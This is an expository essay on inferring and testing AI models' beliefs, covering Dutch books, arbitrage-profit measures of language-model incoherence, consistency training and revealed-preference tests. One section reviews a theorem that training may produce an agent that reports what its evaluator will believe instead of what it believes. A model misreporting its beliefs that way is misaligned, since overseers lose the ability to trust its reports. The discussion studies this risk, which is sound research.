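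De Finetti defined subjective probability by betting rates. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, notes that most later theorists tried to separate belief from value by imagining bets with abstract prizes whose utility is the same in every state of the world. He thinks this was a mistake. In his view, belief cannot be measured numerically apart from attitudes to money, and betting rates are enough for statistics and decision analysis.

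Learning from evidence illustrates why he might be right. Suppose a new forecast arrives and the agent's price for the rain contract moves from $0.50 to $0.80, so the odds implied by the price rise from 1 to 4. If the forecast doesn't change k, the odds of the underlying belief have also risen fourfold, whatever they were before.

| Value of a dollar in rain, relative to a dry day | Degree of belief at $0.50 | Degree of belief at $0.80 |
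|---|---|---|
| the same | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| twice as much | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| half as much | 2/3 | 8/9 |

The observer can tell how strongly the agent treated the forecast as evidence of rain, but not which row describes the agent. Knowing that strength is enough to check whether the agent updates sensibly, and the price alone is enough to predict its next small trade.

Separating an agent's probabilities from its values matters when someone else wants to use the probabilities. A patient choosing a treatment wants to combine the doctor's probabilities with their own values, but a risk-neutral probability already includes the doctor's values. A couple deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors could make a serious mistake by using the café model's price as a forecast.

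### Other rules for the same choices

Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. Savage's representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability distribution and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. In 2000 Lyle Zynda asked why this should tell us what the agent believes, since another rule can describe the same preferences. He replaced each probability P with a number b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. An agent with a probability of 0.55 for rain has a b of 5.95 for rain and 5.05 for a dry day. These add up to 11, but a certain event has a b of 10, so b does not follow the laws of probability. If the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its b, subtracts that utility and sums the results, it gets nine times the expected utility, so it makes the same choices.

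Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raised a related objection in 2011. They argued that a representation theorem shows only that an agent can be described as if it maximised expected utility, not that the agent has the degrees of belief and utilities in that description or uses them to decide.

Zynda's example seems to me less troubling than state-dependent utility for anyone who wants a forecast. We can convert b back into a probability, as we convert Fahrenheit into Celsius, and an interpretationist can reasonably prefer the more familiar scale. With state-dependent utility, the rival descriptions imply different forecasts. An agent that thinks the chance of rain is 1/3 and one that thinks it is 2/3 disagree about how often it will rain on days like this one, even if they trade identically.

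### When the agent may be making mistakes

All of these cases assume that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers their goals. They split an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning and biases. False beliefs belong there too, so an observer has to identify the planner to identify the beliefs.

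They assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly those actions. One of their appendices gives an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if his two hidden cards are the remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win.

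Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any. Applied to the model that trades rain contracts, they are roughly these:

- The model wants nothing and mechanically carries out its trades.
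- It wants only to make exactly the trades it makes, and always does what it wants most at that moment.
- It wants to avoid exactly those trades, and always does what it wants least.

A programmer who has a program for the model's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to write any of these explanations, so none can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds very little to the program. For example, the reverse of "the model wants money and pursues it fairly well" is "the model wants to lose money and is correspondingly bad at losing it". The two changes cancel out, so the predicted behaviour is the same. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

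Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these absurd explanations are nearly as simple as possible. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex. They argue that it would have to include how much each bias distorts each decision, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind when someone argues with them. Nobody has yet found a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour.

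A critic can accept all that evidence and still doubt the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and perhaps the shortest program that generates it combines human goals with human reasoning. If so, the absurd explanations would have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer. The sensible explanation contains information about biases that is not in the behaviour, but every program contains some information that is not in its output, such as the order of its steps.

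The critic can also object that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. One could describe the history of the universe as the result of elaborate starting conditions and laws that do nothing, or of no starting conditions and laws that list every event, and physicists are not greatly worried by this. But correct predictions of every experiment would give physicists most of what they want, while an observer who predicts every trade still does not know whether the model assigns a high probability to rain.

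The observer can't settle which explanation is right by asking the agent. What the agent says is part of its behaviour, so each explanation already accounts for it, and whether to believe the answer depends on which explanation is right.

The reversed explanation is the hardest to rule out. If the sensible version's program were ten bits shorter, a simplicity rule that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit would favour it by about a thousand to one. But Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the difference in length is small, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language. The observer would then be relying on a choice of language that no behaviour can justify. I think their conjecture remains open, but that they are right on the more basic point that the observer must assume something about what the agent wants or how well it reasons.

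### Training a model to say what it believes

If the observer is also the developer, another approach is to train the agent to report its beliefs honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines when this can work. A variable is latent if the people asking about it can't observe it. In the paper's main example, an AI system receives weather reports with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same reports, but nobody measured sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it.

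Friedl and colleagues represent the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the reward used in training. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent has its own model of the world, which may differ from the true one. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's model. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its goal under every change in conditions, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge.

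An evaluator, human or automatic, rewards the answer it considers most likely to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Throughout training, the agent then earns the same reward whether it says what is true or what the evaluator will think is true, and the two answers differ only afterwards. So if the training method selects agents only by how well they do in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

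The proof depends mainly on the condition of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers know, training could yield either agent. They say in the abstract that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But the theorem they prove would not apply if developers knew that the training algorithm favoured honest agents for a reason other than the feedback, such as how easily a network learns to report its own estimate. They also prove only that the bad outcome "may" occur, not how likely it is.

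The proof also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The result about learnable mistakes is further limited to environments with a single decision and a single reward, where the best policy depends on the conditions and the agent's answer affects only its reward. It holds for almost all such environments.

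Scoring rules remain valid despite the theorem because they reward an agent whose goal is already fixed, in the situation where it makes its report. Friedl and colleagues instead want an agent that answers honestly when no reward follows, and they ask it for a single best guess rather than probabilities. They suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to get feedback that does not depend on behaviour alone. Unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, honest agents and evaluator-simulators behave differently in some situations, so a tester could in principle catch the simulator by asking a question whose answer the tester happens to know but the evaluator would get wrong.

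In trades, too, an evaluator decides what a contract pays. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a gauge reports rain, and the gauge misses a tenth of rainy days but never reports rain on a dry one. A model with a degree of belief of 0.55 in rain should then value the contract at 0.55 × 0.90, or just under $0.50. That price reflects the model's belief about the gauge's reading, so an observer has to know how the gauge fails to infer the model's belief about rain.

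### Assumptions that single out a belief

The simplest remedy is to assume that the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. This is plausible for a trading program trained only on profit, if the stakes are small and it has no other business that depends on the weather. It is less plausible for a language model that manages a company, or one that has learned from human writing to find some bets distasteful. Such a model might refuse a cheap contract on an earthquake because it doesn't want to profit from one, and this would look like confidence that no earthquake will happen. The assumption also doesn't account for bidding strategy, which can make a price differ from the contract's value to the agent when other traders respond.

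An experimenter can try to set a language model's goal by instruction: "Score as many points as you can. A point counts the same whatever the weather." The experimenter can then partly test whether the model adopts that goal. If the model buys at up to 0.55 points, the experimenter can tell it that points now count double when it rains, and the limit should rise to 0.71. If the limit stays at 0.55, the model either isn't following the instruction or can't work out what it implies.

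But passing this test does not rule out a hidden preference. A model with a degree of belief of 0.38 that already valued points twice as much in the rain would also start at 0.55 and move to 0.71, because the new instruction multiplies the existing k. Instructions work best when the model has no obvious reason to care about the event.

An experimenter can look for such a preference by setting several tasks with different payoffs that all depend on the same event. The model might price a rain contract, stock a shop with umbrellas and decide whether to move a wedding indoors. If moving the wedding loses 10 points and staying outside loses 20 only if it rains, the model should move it when its degree of belief in rain is above 1/2. If the model valued money differently in the rain because of the role it was playing, its choices as café manager and as umbrella seller should imply different probabilities.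 Agreement across the tasks is therefore evidence against that explanation, but not against a distortion that affects every task equally. Researchers who let utilities vary between tasks also still need to restrict them in some way.

Paying the agent in lottery tickets, which give a chance of a fixed prize, removes the effect of risk aversion but not of state-dependent utility. If the prize is worth k times as much when it rains, the agent values a bet on rain the same as a qk/(qk + 1 − q) chance of the prize, which is the same risk-neutral probability as before. The method therefore requires a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event. Points towards a final score may qualify, if the model chooses more points over fewer and reasons correctly about compound probabilities.

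Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to supplement an agent's actual preferences with its preferences under hypothetical probabilities. This is awkward with people but fairly easy with a language model. The experimenter describes a day on which the chance of rain is known to be 50% and finds the price at which the model is indifferent. If that price is $0.67, k is about 2, and a price of $0.50 for tomorrow's real contract implies a 1/3 degree of belief in rain. The experimenter can test this value of k at a stated chance of 20%, where it predicts a price of about $0.33.

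The calculation is reliable only if the model accepts the stated chance of rain and values money in the imagined rain as it does in real rain. A model that raises every stated chance because the prompt mentions dark clouds would produce the same prices as one that needs money when it rains. Leaving the clouds out of the prompt would remove one reason for the model to change the stated chance.

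## How can a set of stated probabilities be shown to fit no single belief?

Several stated probabilities may fit no single belief, even though a single price fits many. Suppose a language model says in one conversation that the chance of rain in Paris tomorrow is 55%, and in another that the chance of a dry day is 50%. Either answer is reasonable alone, but no degree of belief in rain fits both, because the two should sum to 1 and instead sum to 1.05. An observer can establish this without knowing the model's goals or waiting to see whether it rains.

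A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. De Finetti showed that incoherent prices expose an agent to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually at its own prices but that together lose it money whatever happens. For example, if the model's answers are treated as prices for contracts that pay $1, a trader might sell it a rain contract for $0.55 and a dry-day contract for $0.50. Exactly one of the contracts will pay out, so the trader collects $1.05 and pays $1, and the model loses $0.05 whatever the weather. Even if the model had traded with real money, a greater need for money on wet days would not explain these prices, because the risk-neutral probabilities of rain and of a dry day also sum to 1.

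### De Finetti's theorem

The theorem covers any finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ for which an agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The events divide the possibilities into atoms, the finest outcomes that they distinguish. "Rain" and "wind", for example, give four atoms: both, rain only, wind only and neither. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in atom j and 0 if it does not. The stated probabilities are coherent if there are probabilities π₁, …, πₘ for the atoms, none negative and summing to 1, such that for every event

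pᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ.

In other words, each event's probability is the total probability of the atoms in which it occurs.

An arbitrageur buys bᵢ contracts on event i at price pᵢ, where a negative bᵢ means a sale. The profit in atom j is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and a Dutch book is a choice of stakes bᵢ that makes this profit positive in every atom. According to the theorem, a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

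The easier direction is that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. If the probabilities are coherent, the arbitrageur's average profit over the atoms, weighting each by its πⱼ, is Σᵢ bᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ), which is zero because every bracket is zero. A profit that was positive in every atom would have a positive average, so no set of bets can guarantee a profit.

The other direction can be proved geometrically. A list of n probabilities is a point in n-dimensional space. Each atom gives a point made of 0s and 1s, which records the events that occur in it. The coherent lists are the mixtures of these points, and they form a solid with flat faces. An incoherent list lies outside the solid, so a flat surface separates the two. This means there are numbers b₁, …, bₙ for which Σᵢ bᵢMᵢⱼ exceeds Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ in every atom j. The first sum is what the stakes b pay in atom j and the second is what they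 cost, so these stakes are a Dutch book. Linear duality is the result that either the conditions on π have a solution or the conditions on b do, but never both.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Language models' answers are rarely coherent to the last decimal, so a yes-or-no test is of little use. The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how incoherent a set of answers is by the largest profit per unit staked that a Dutch book can guarantee:

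ℓ(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the arbitrageur's profit in the worst atom, and the arbitrageur chooses the stakes b to make that profit as large as possible. The total stake, Σᵢ |bᵢ|, counts both contracts bought and contracts sold, and capping it at 1 keeps the profit finite. A computer can solve this as a linear program that maximises a number t, subject to the profit being at least t in every atom. Andrews and Sarkar call the result the arbitrage profit.

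The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. For any coherent set c₁, …, cₙ, a book's guaranteed profit cannot exceed its average profit, Σᵢ bᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ), under the distribution behind c. Since the stakes total at most 1, that average cannot exceed the largest gap between a cᵢ and its pᵢ. This limit is tightest for the nearest coherent set, and the minimax theorem, which here lets us swap the maximum and minimum, guarantees that some book reaches it. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that this equality was already known from work on measures of incoherence.

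In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the payout from one of the purchased contracts covers the payout owed on the sold one. Otherwise, no contract pays out. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722, so the sure profit is 0.01113.

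Raising each narrow range by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount brings both sides to 0.8056, and no smaller adjustment would make them equal. The smallest half-spread that would protect the model from a sure loss is also 0.01113. If the model sold contracts at its stated probability plus 0.01113 and bought them at its stated probability minus 0.01113, the arbitrageur would pay 0.8056 for the narrow ranges and receive 0.8056 for the wide one. This follows from Peter Walley's result, restated by Dragonevskiy, that an agent with separate buying and selling prices avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities lies between them. An observer could therefore describe the model's belief as vague by about a percentage point either way, instead of contradictory.

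If the arbitrage profit is zero, no further test of the same answers could find a conflict. Asking more questions might reveal one, and can never lower the profit, because the arbitrageur can ignore the new answers. The calculation grows quickly with the number of events, because n logically unrelated events have 2ⁿ atoms. This is one reason theorists also study Dutch books by traders with limited computation.

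### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that the next day's return would fall in some combination of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. They collected 365,100 answers, 345,500 of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI had released just before the first of these dates.

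GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, although the sample included much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its mean profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, and the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, since it moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and so adds at most that much profit. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities would have had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

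The models differed far less in accuracy. Their mean Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, which probably leaves little room for a better score. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

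Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent forecasts need not be accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The correlation between coherence and accuracy comes from a comparison of existing models, and both may reflect a model's general ability. The correlation therefore gives little reason to expect that making a particular model more coherent would make it more accurate.

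The measure needs no outcomes, so it can be applied to forecasts about the distant future. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the mean for the next day.

### Changing how the questions are asked

Questions that link several events produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added the 16 joint events, such as both returns falling below −1, the profit rose by 0.0024. Because part of that rise could come from having more questions, they also compared sets of eight events, four about one stock alone and four about both. In the linked sets, but not in the others, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events. The linked sets gave a profit 0.00097 higher on average, and a similar comparison across two days gave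 a difference of 0.0021.

They also varied the wording and grouping of the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, while keeping the 14 events the same:

| Change to the question | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add the share of the 60 returns in each range | lower |
| Tell the model to count those shares and then use its judgement | much higher |
| Name the company | slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |
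| Ask about an event and its complement together | lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | higher for most remarks |

The results differed sharply depending on whether the model was given the shares or told to count them, probably because a model that counts afresh in every session can miscount differently each time. Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical across all five attempts. The incoherence was mostly a stable feature of how the model answered each question.

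The irrelevant remarks were notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Some of them raised the profit about tenfold. In one of the most damaging, the person wrote that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A small pull towards such a number is enough to raise the profit. If the model moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, its probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 1.04, and the arbitrageur gains 0.02 per unit staked.

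That result may not show a defect. The note supports the event in one session and its complement in another, so a forecaster who gave the gut feeling any weight would also state probabilities that don't sum to one. This explanation doesn't apply to the cup of coffee or the phone battery at 70%, both of which also raised the profit.

These experiments all concern stock returns, and most test one model. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that other subjects might give different results and that the ranking of the 15 models might change with the wording.

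### Testing chosen relations

An earlier approach tests particular logical relations instead of everything a set of answers implies. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such relations. For example, a forecaster should give the same probability to a question and its paraphrase, and its probability for "A and B" should equal its probability for A times its probability for B given A. The researchers took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write related ones, and asked the forecaster each one separately.

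Their arbitrageur trades with a market maker whose payments are logarithmic. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event occurs, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The measure is therefore more sensitive near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite give a profit of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.06. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both. The logarithmic version suits an observer who cares a lot about the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk.

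Paleka and colleagues counted a violation as serious if it was at least as large as giving an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.60. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had serious violations on 58% of the market questions paired with their negations. Across forecasters, violations of the rule for "A and B" had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, and for all ten checks together, they were 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score almost as strongly as the ten checks did, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the connection could therefore come from stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting.

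A chosen set of checks can miss a conflict that involves more events than any single check covers. If exactly one of rain, snow and a dry day must happen, and a model gives each a probability of 0.40, any two of its answers are compatible but all three sum to 1.20 instead of 1. The linear program would find this conflict in any set that included the three events. But to use it, the researcher must know how all the events relate, which is easy for ranges of stock returns and much harder for questions about politics.

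### Incoherent answers and coherent beliefs

Andrews and Sarkar also stress that their measure describes a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. Incoherent answers prove that no single distribution produced all of them unaltered, but the model could still have a coherent belief that it reports with some distortion.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a regular distortion of this kind. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that the laws of probability require to be zero. Sums with as many terms added as subtracted were near zero on average. Sums with one extra added term were above zero, and those with two extra were higher still. People show the same pattern.

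Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a model from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. The judge imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation that favours middling probabilities. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20 for two mutually exclusive events, and 0.50 for either happening. The answers become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which are incoherent because the first two sum to 0.60. The underlying probabilities are still coherent, and an observer who knew N and β could recover them. But a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the cases, fits the data equally well. The Bayesian Sampler also predicts that the parts will sum to more than the whole, whereas in the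 stock-return example they sum to less.

Answers may also conflict because a model's estimates vary with the wording of a question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated this effect from lasting conflict in seven recent models. In one type of problem, the model saw a news source's track record and judged whether a claim was true. In separate sessions, it gave the probability that the source was careful, the probability of the claim if the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careless. By the law of total probability, these three probabilities determine what the direct answer should be. Potash repeated some problems in three wordings and estimated how much of the mismatch remained after removing the effect of wording.

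The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average mismatches of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average mismatch of 0.26 in log-odds. For GLM, most of this came from wording, and the remainder, 0.11, was not clearly different from zero. For Gemini, a mismatch of 0.28 remained, which can exceed the average because this figure gives large mismatches more weight. Averaging over several wordings could therefore recover a nearly coherent set of probabilities from GLM but not from Gemini. Within each model, larger mismatches went with less accurate answers, partly because two routes to the same probability cannot both be right if they disagree.

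Separate sessions may also express the beliefs of different agents, as Goldstein and Lederman would say. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that batch. Andrews and Sarkar did this by telling the model in every session that it was a probabilistic forecaster. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 events together and less so when given them one at a time. It may have held one belief throughout and expressed it better when given the whole list, or it may have made up a consistent set of numbers only when asked about all the events at once.

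### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty in training, which developers could do because it can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for a whole group of related answers, hoping it will learn to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. Neither paper tests its proposal.

A simpler remedy is to leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent set. Using the sum of squared changes as the distance guarantees a better total Brier score. For example, if a model gives 0.40 to rain and 0.70 to a dry day, the correction changes these to 0.35 and 0.65. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.85 to 0.845 if it rains and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it does not. But if it rains, the forecast of rain has become worse, and the improvement comes entirely from the other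 answer. The correction therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast of rain alone. When Paleka and colleagues used a similar correction on GPT-4o-mini, its forecasts became more consistent on the relations they corrected, but not reliably more consistent on other relations or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1 forecast an event and several related ones, and a smaller model trained for the task revised the probabilities after reading them all along with the reasoning. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations of three kinds of logical relation by 82–90%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved it by only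 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from pooling the evidence collected for related questions, with consistency as a by-product.

Training on accuracy alone has had a mixed effect on consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts. Its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall. Violations of the limits on the probability of "A and B" fell by 75%, but consistency between a question and its negation got worse.

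Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against an arbitrageur, penalising it for the profit the arbitrageur could make on pairs of its answers. The pairs were either a statement and its negation or one statement in two question formats. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model's probabilities also stopped tracking the truth. Models that collapsed either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers prevented this in most of a further ten runs, and accuracy on new facts was then slightly higher than in models trained on the facts alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still collapsed. The results come from a single-author preprint on small models, but the theory would lead us to expect these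 failures.

A wider choice of bets would catch a model that answers 0.5 to everything. Its answers are coherent for any statement and its negation, but it would give 0.5 each to rain, snow and a dry day, and an arbitrageur could profit by selling it bets on all three. The model with extreme and consistent falsehoods is coherent on every set of bets, so detecting its failure requires questions with known answers.

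## How can a record of trades be shown to fit no belief?

A trading record usually shows only what the agent bought and at what prices, with no stated probabilities. Economists can still test whether any belief fits the record. They use methods from revealed preference theory, which infers an agent's preferences from what it chose and what else it could have afforded.

Suppose a language model can buy both rain contracts and dry contracts. It receives the same forecast in two sessions and spends its whole budget in each:

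| Budget | Price of a rain contract | Price of a dry contract | Rain contracts bought | Dry contracts bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| $2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Each purchase is sensible for some degree of belief in rain, but no degree of belief makes sense of both.

### Testing for a utility function

The oldest test ignores probability and treats rain contracts and dry contracts as two ordinary goods, like tea and bread. An agent that buys portfolio A when it could have afforded portfolio B reveals that it likes A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less than A, the agent reveals that it strictly prefers A, because it could have bought B and a little more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles in these preferences, so if a chain of choices shows that the agent likes A at least as much as B, the agent must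 never have bought B when A would have cost less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for such data. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, gives the theorem in its modern form. Let xₖ be the portfolio bought in purchase k, pₖ the prices and pₖ·x the cost of portfolio x at those prices. The data satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers Uₖ and λₖ, with every λₖ positive, such that for all pairs of purchases j and k

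Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ).

Here Uₖ is the utility of portfolio k and λₖ is the value of an extra dollar in that budget. When such numbers exist, an increasing, concave utility function fits the data. Concave means each further unit is worth no more than the one before.

The model's purchases pass the test. The $1 portfolio would have cost $0.90 at the prices of the $2 purchase, so choosing the $2 portfolio reveals a preference for it. The $2 portfolio would have cost $1.80 at the prices of the $1 purchase, which exceeds the $1 budget, so that purchase doesn't reveal the opposite preference and there is no cycle. The inequalities hold with utilities of 0 for the $1 portfolio and 1.2 for the $2 portfolio, and with λ equal to 2 for the $1 budget and 1 for the $2 budget.

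### Testing for a belief and a utility function together

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the matching test for expected utility. They assume that the agent has one degree of belief for each state, that a dollar has the same utility in every state, and that utility is concave, so the agent does not seek risk.

Take the $1 purchase, and let q be the degree of belief in rain and u′(x) the utility of one more dollar to an agent that will receive x. If the model chose the best portfolio, it could not gain by moving a cent from one contract to the other. The last cent spent on each must therefore have bought the same expected utility:

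q × u′(1.2)/0.60 = (1 − q) × u′(0.7)/0.40.

Because u is concave, u′(1.2) is no larger than u′(0.7), so q/(1 − q) must be at least 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, which means q is at least 0.6. The model bought more of the pricier contract, which a risk-averse agent does only if it thinks rain is likely enough to justify the price. The same reasoning applied to the $2 purchase gives odds of at most 0.40/0.60, so q is at most 0.4.

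Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this to any number of states and purchases. An observer lists pairs of quantities from the record, where each quantity is the number of contracts on one state bought in one purchase. The list must meet three conditions:

1. In every pair, the quantity on the left is larger than the quantity on the right.
2. Each state appears as often on the left as on the right.
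3. Each purchase appears as often on the left as on the right.

Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the left and right quantities in pair i, and p(aᵢ) and p(bᵢ) for the prices the agent paid per contract. The axiom requires every such list to satisfy

∏ᵢ p(aᵢ)/p(bᵢ) ≤ 1.

In words, once the comparisons balance, the contracts that the agent bought more of cannot have been dearer overall than the ones it bought less of. The balance matters because each best purchase satisfies

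(probability of the state) × u′(quantity) = λ × price,

and the observer sees neither the probabilities nor λ. When each state and each purchase appears equally often on both sides, these unknowns cancel. That leaves a product of marginal utilities, which concavity keeps at or below 1, and the matching product of prices.

For the model, the pairs (1.2, 0.7) and (2.4, 1.4) meet the conditions. Rain is on the left in one pair and on the right in the other, and each purchase appears once on each side. The price product is (0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.40) = 2.25, which is above the limit of 1.

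Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies the axiom exactly when some belief and some concave utility function together explain it. The observer can test this without searching through all the lists, because taking logarithms turns the conditions for the best purchases into linear equations, and a linear program can quickly check whether they have a solution. If they do, and there are only two states, the observer can use the same program to find the lowest and highest odds that fit. For example, the $1 purchase alone would leave q anywhere from 0.6 to just under 1.

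The model fails even without the assumption of risk aversion. At the prices of the $1 purchase, the reversed portfolio of 0.7 rain contracts and 1.2 dry ones would have cost $0.90. An agent that thought a dry day at least as likely as rain would have preferred to buy the reversed portfolio, which it would have liked at least as much, and keep the extra ten cents. So the model must think rain is more likely than not. Reversing the $2 portfolio saves twenty cents, so the model must also think rain is less likely than not. Echenique and Saito trace this kind of conflict to a condition that Larry Epstein published in 2000, which applies to any agent that has a single belief and prefers better chances of more money.

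### Could the model have had a good reason?

The two purchases would fit no belief even if every dollar were worth k times as much to the model when it rains. The factor k multiplies the odds in both purchases, so k × q/(1 − q) would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 2/3. An observer who cannot learn k cannot learn q either, but can still tell that no values of k and q fit both purchases.

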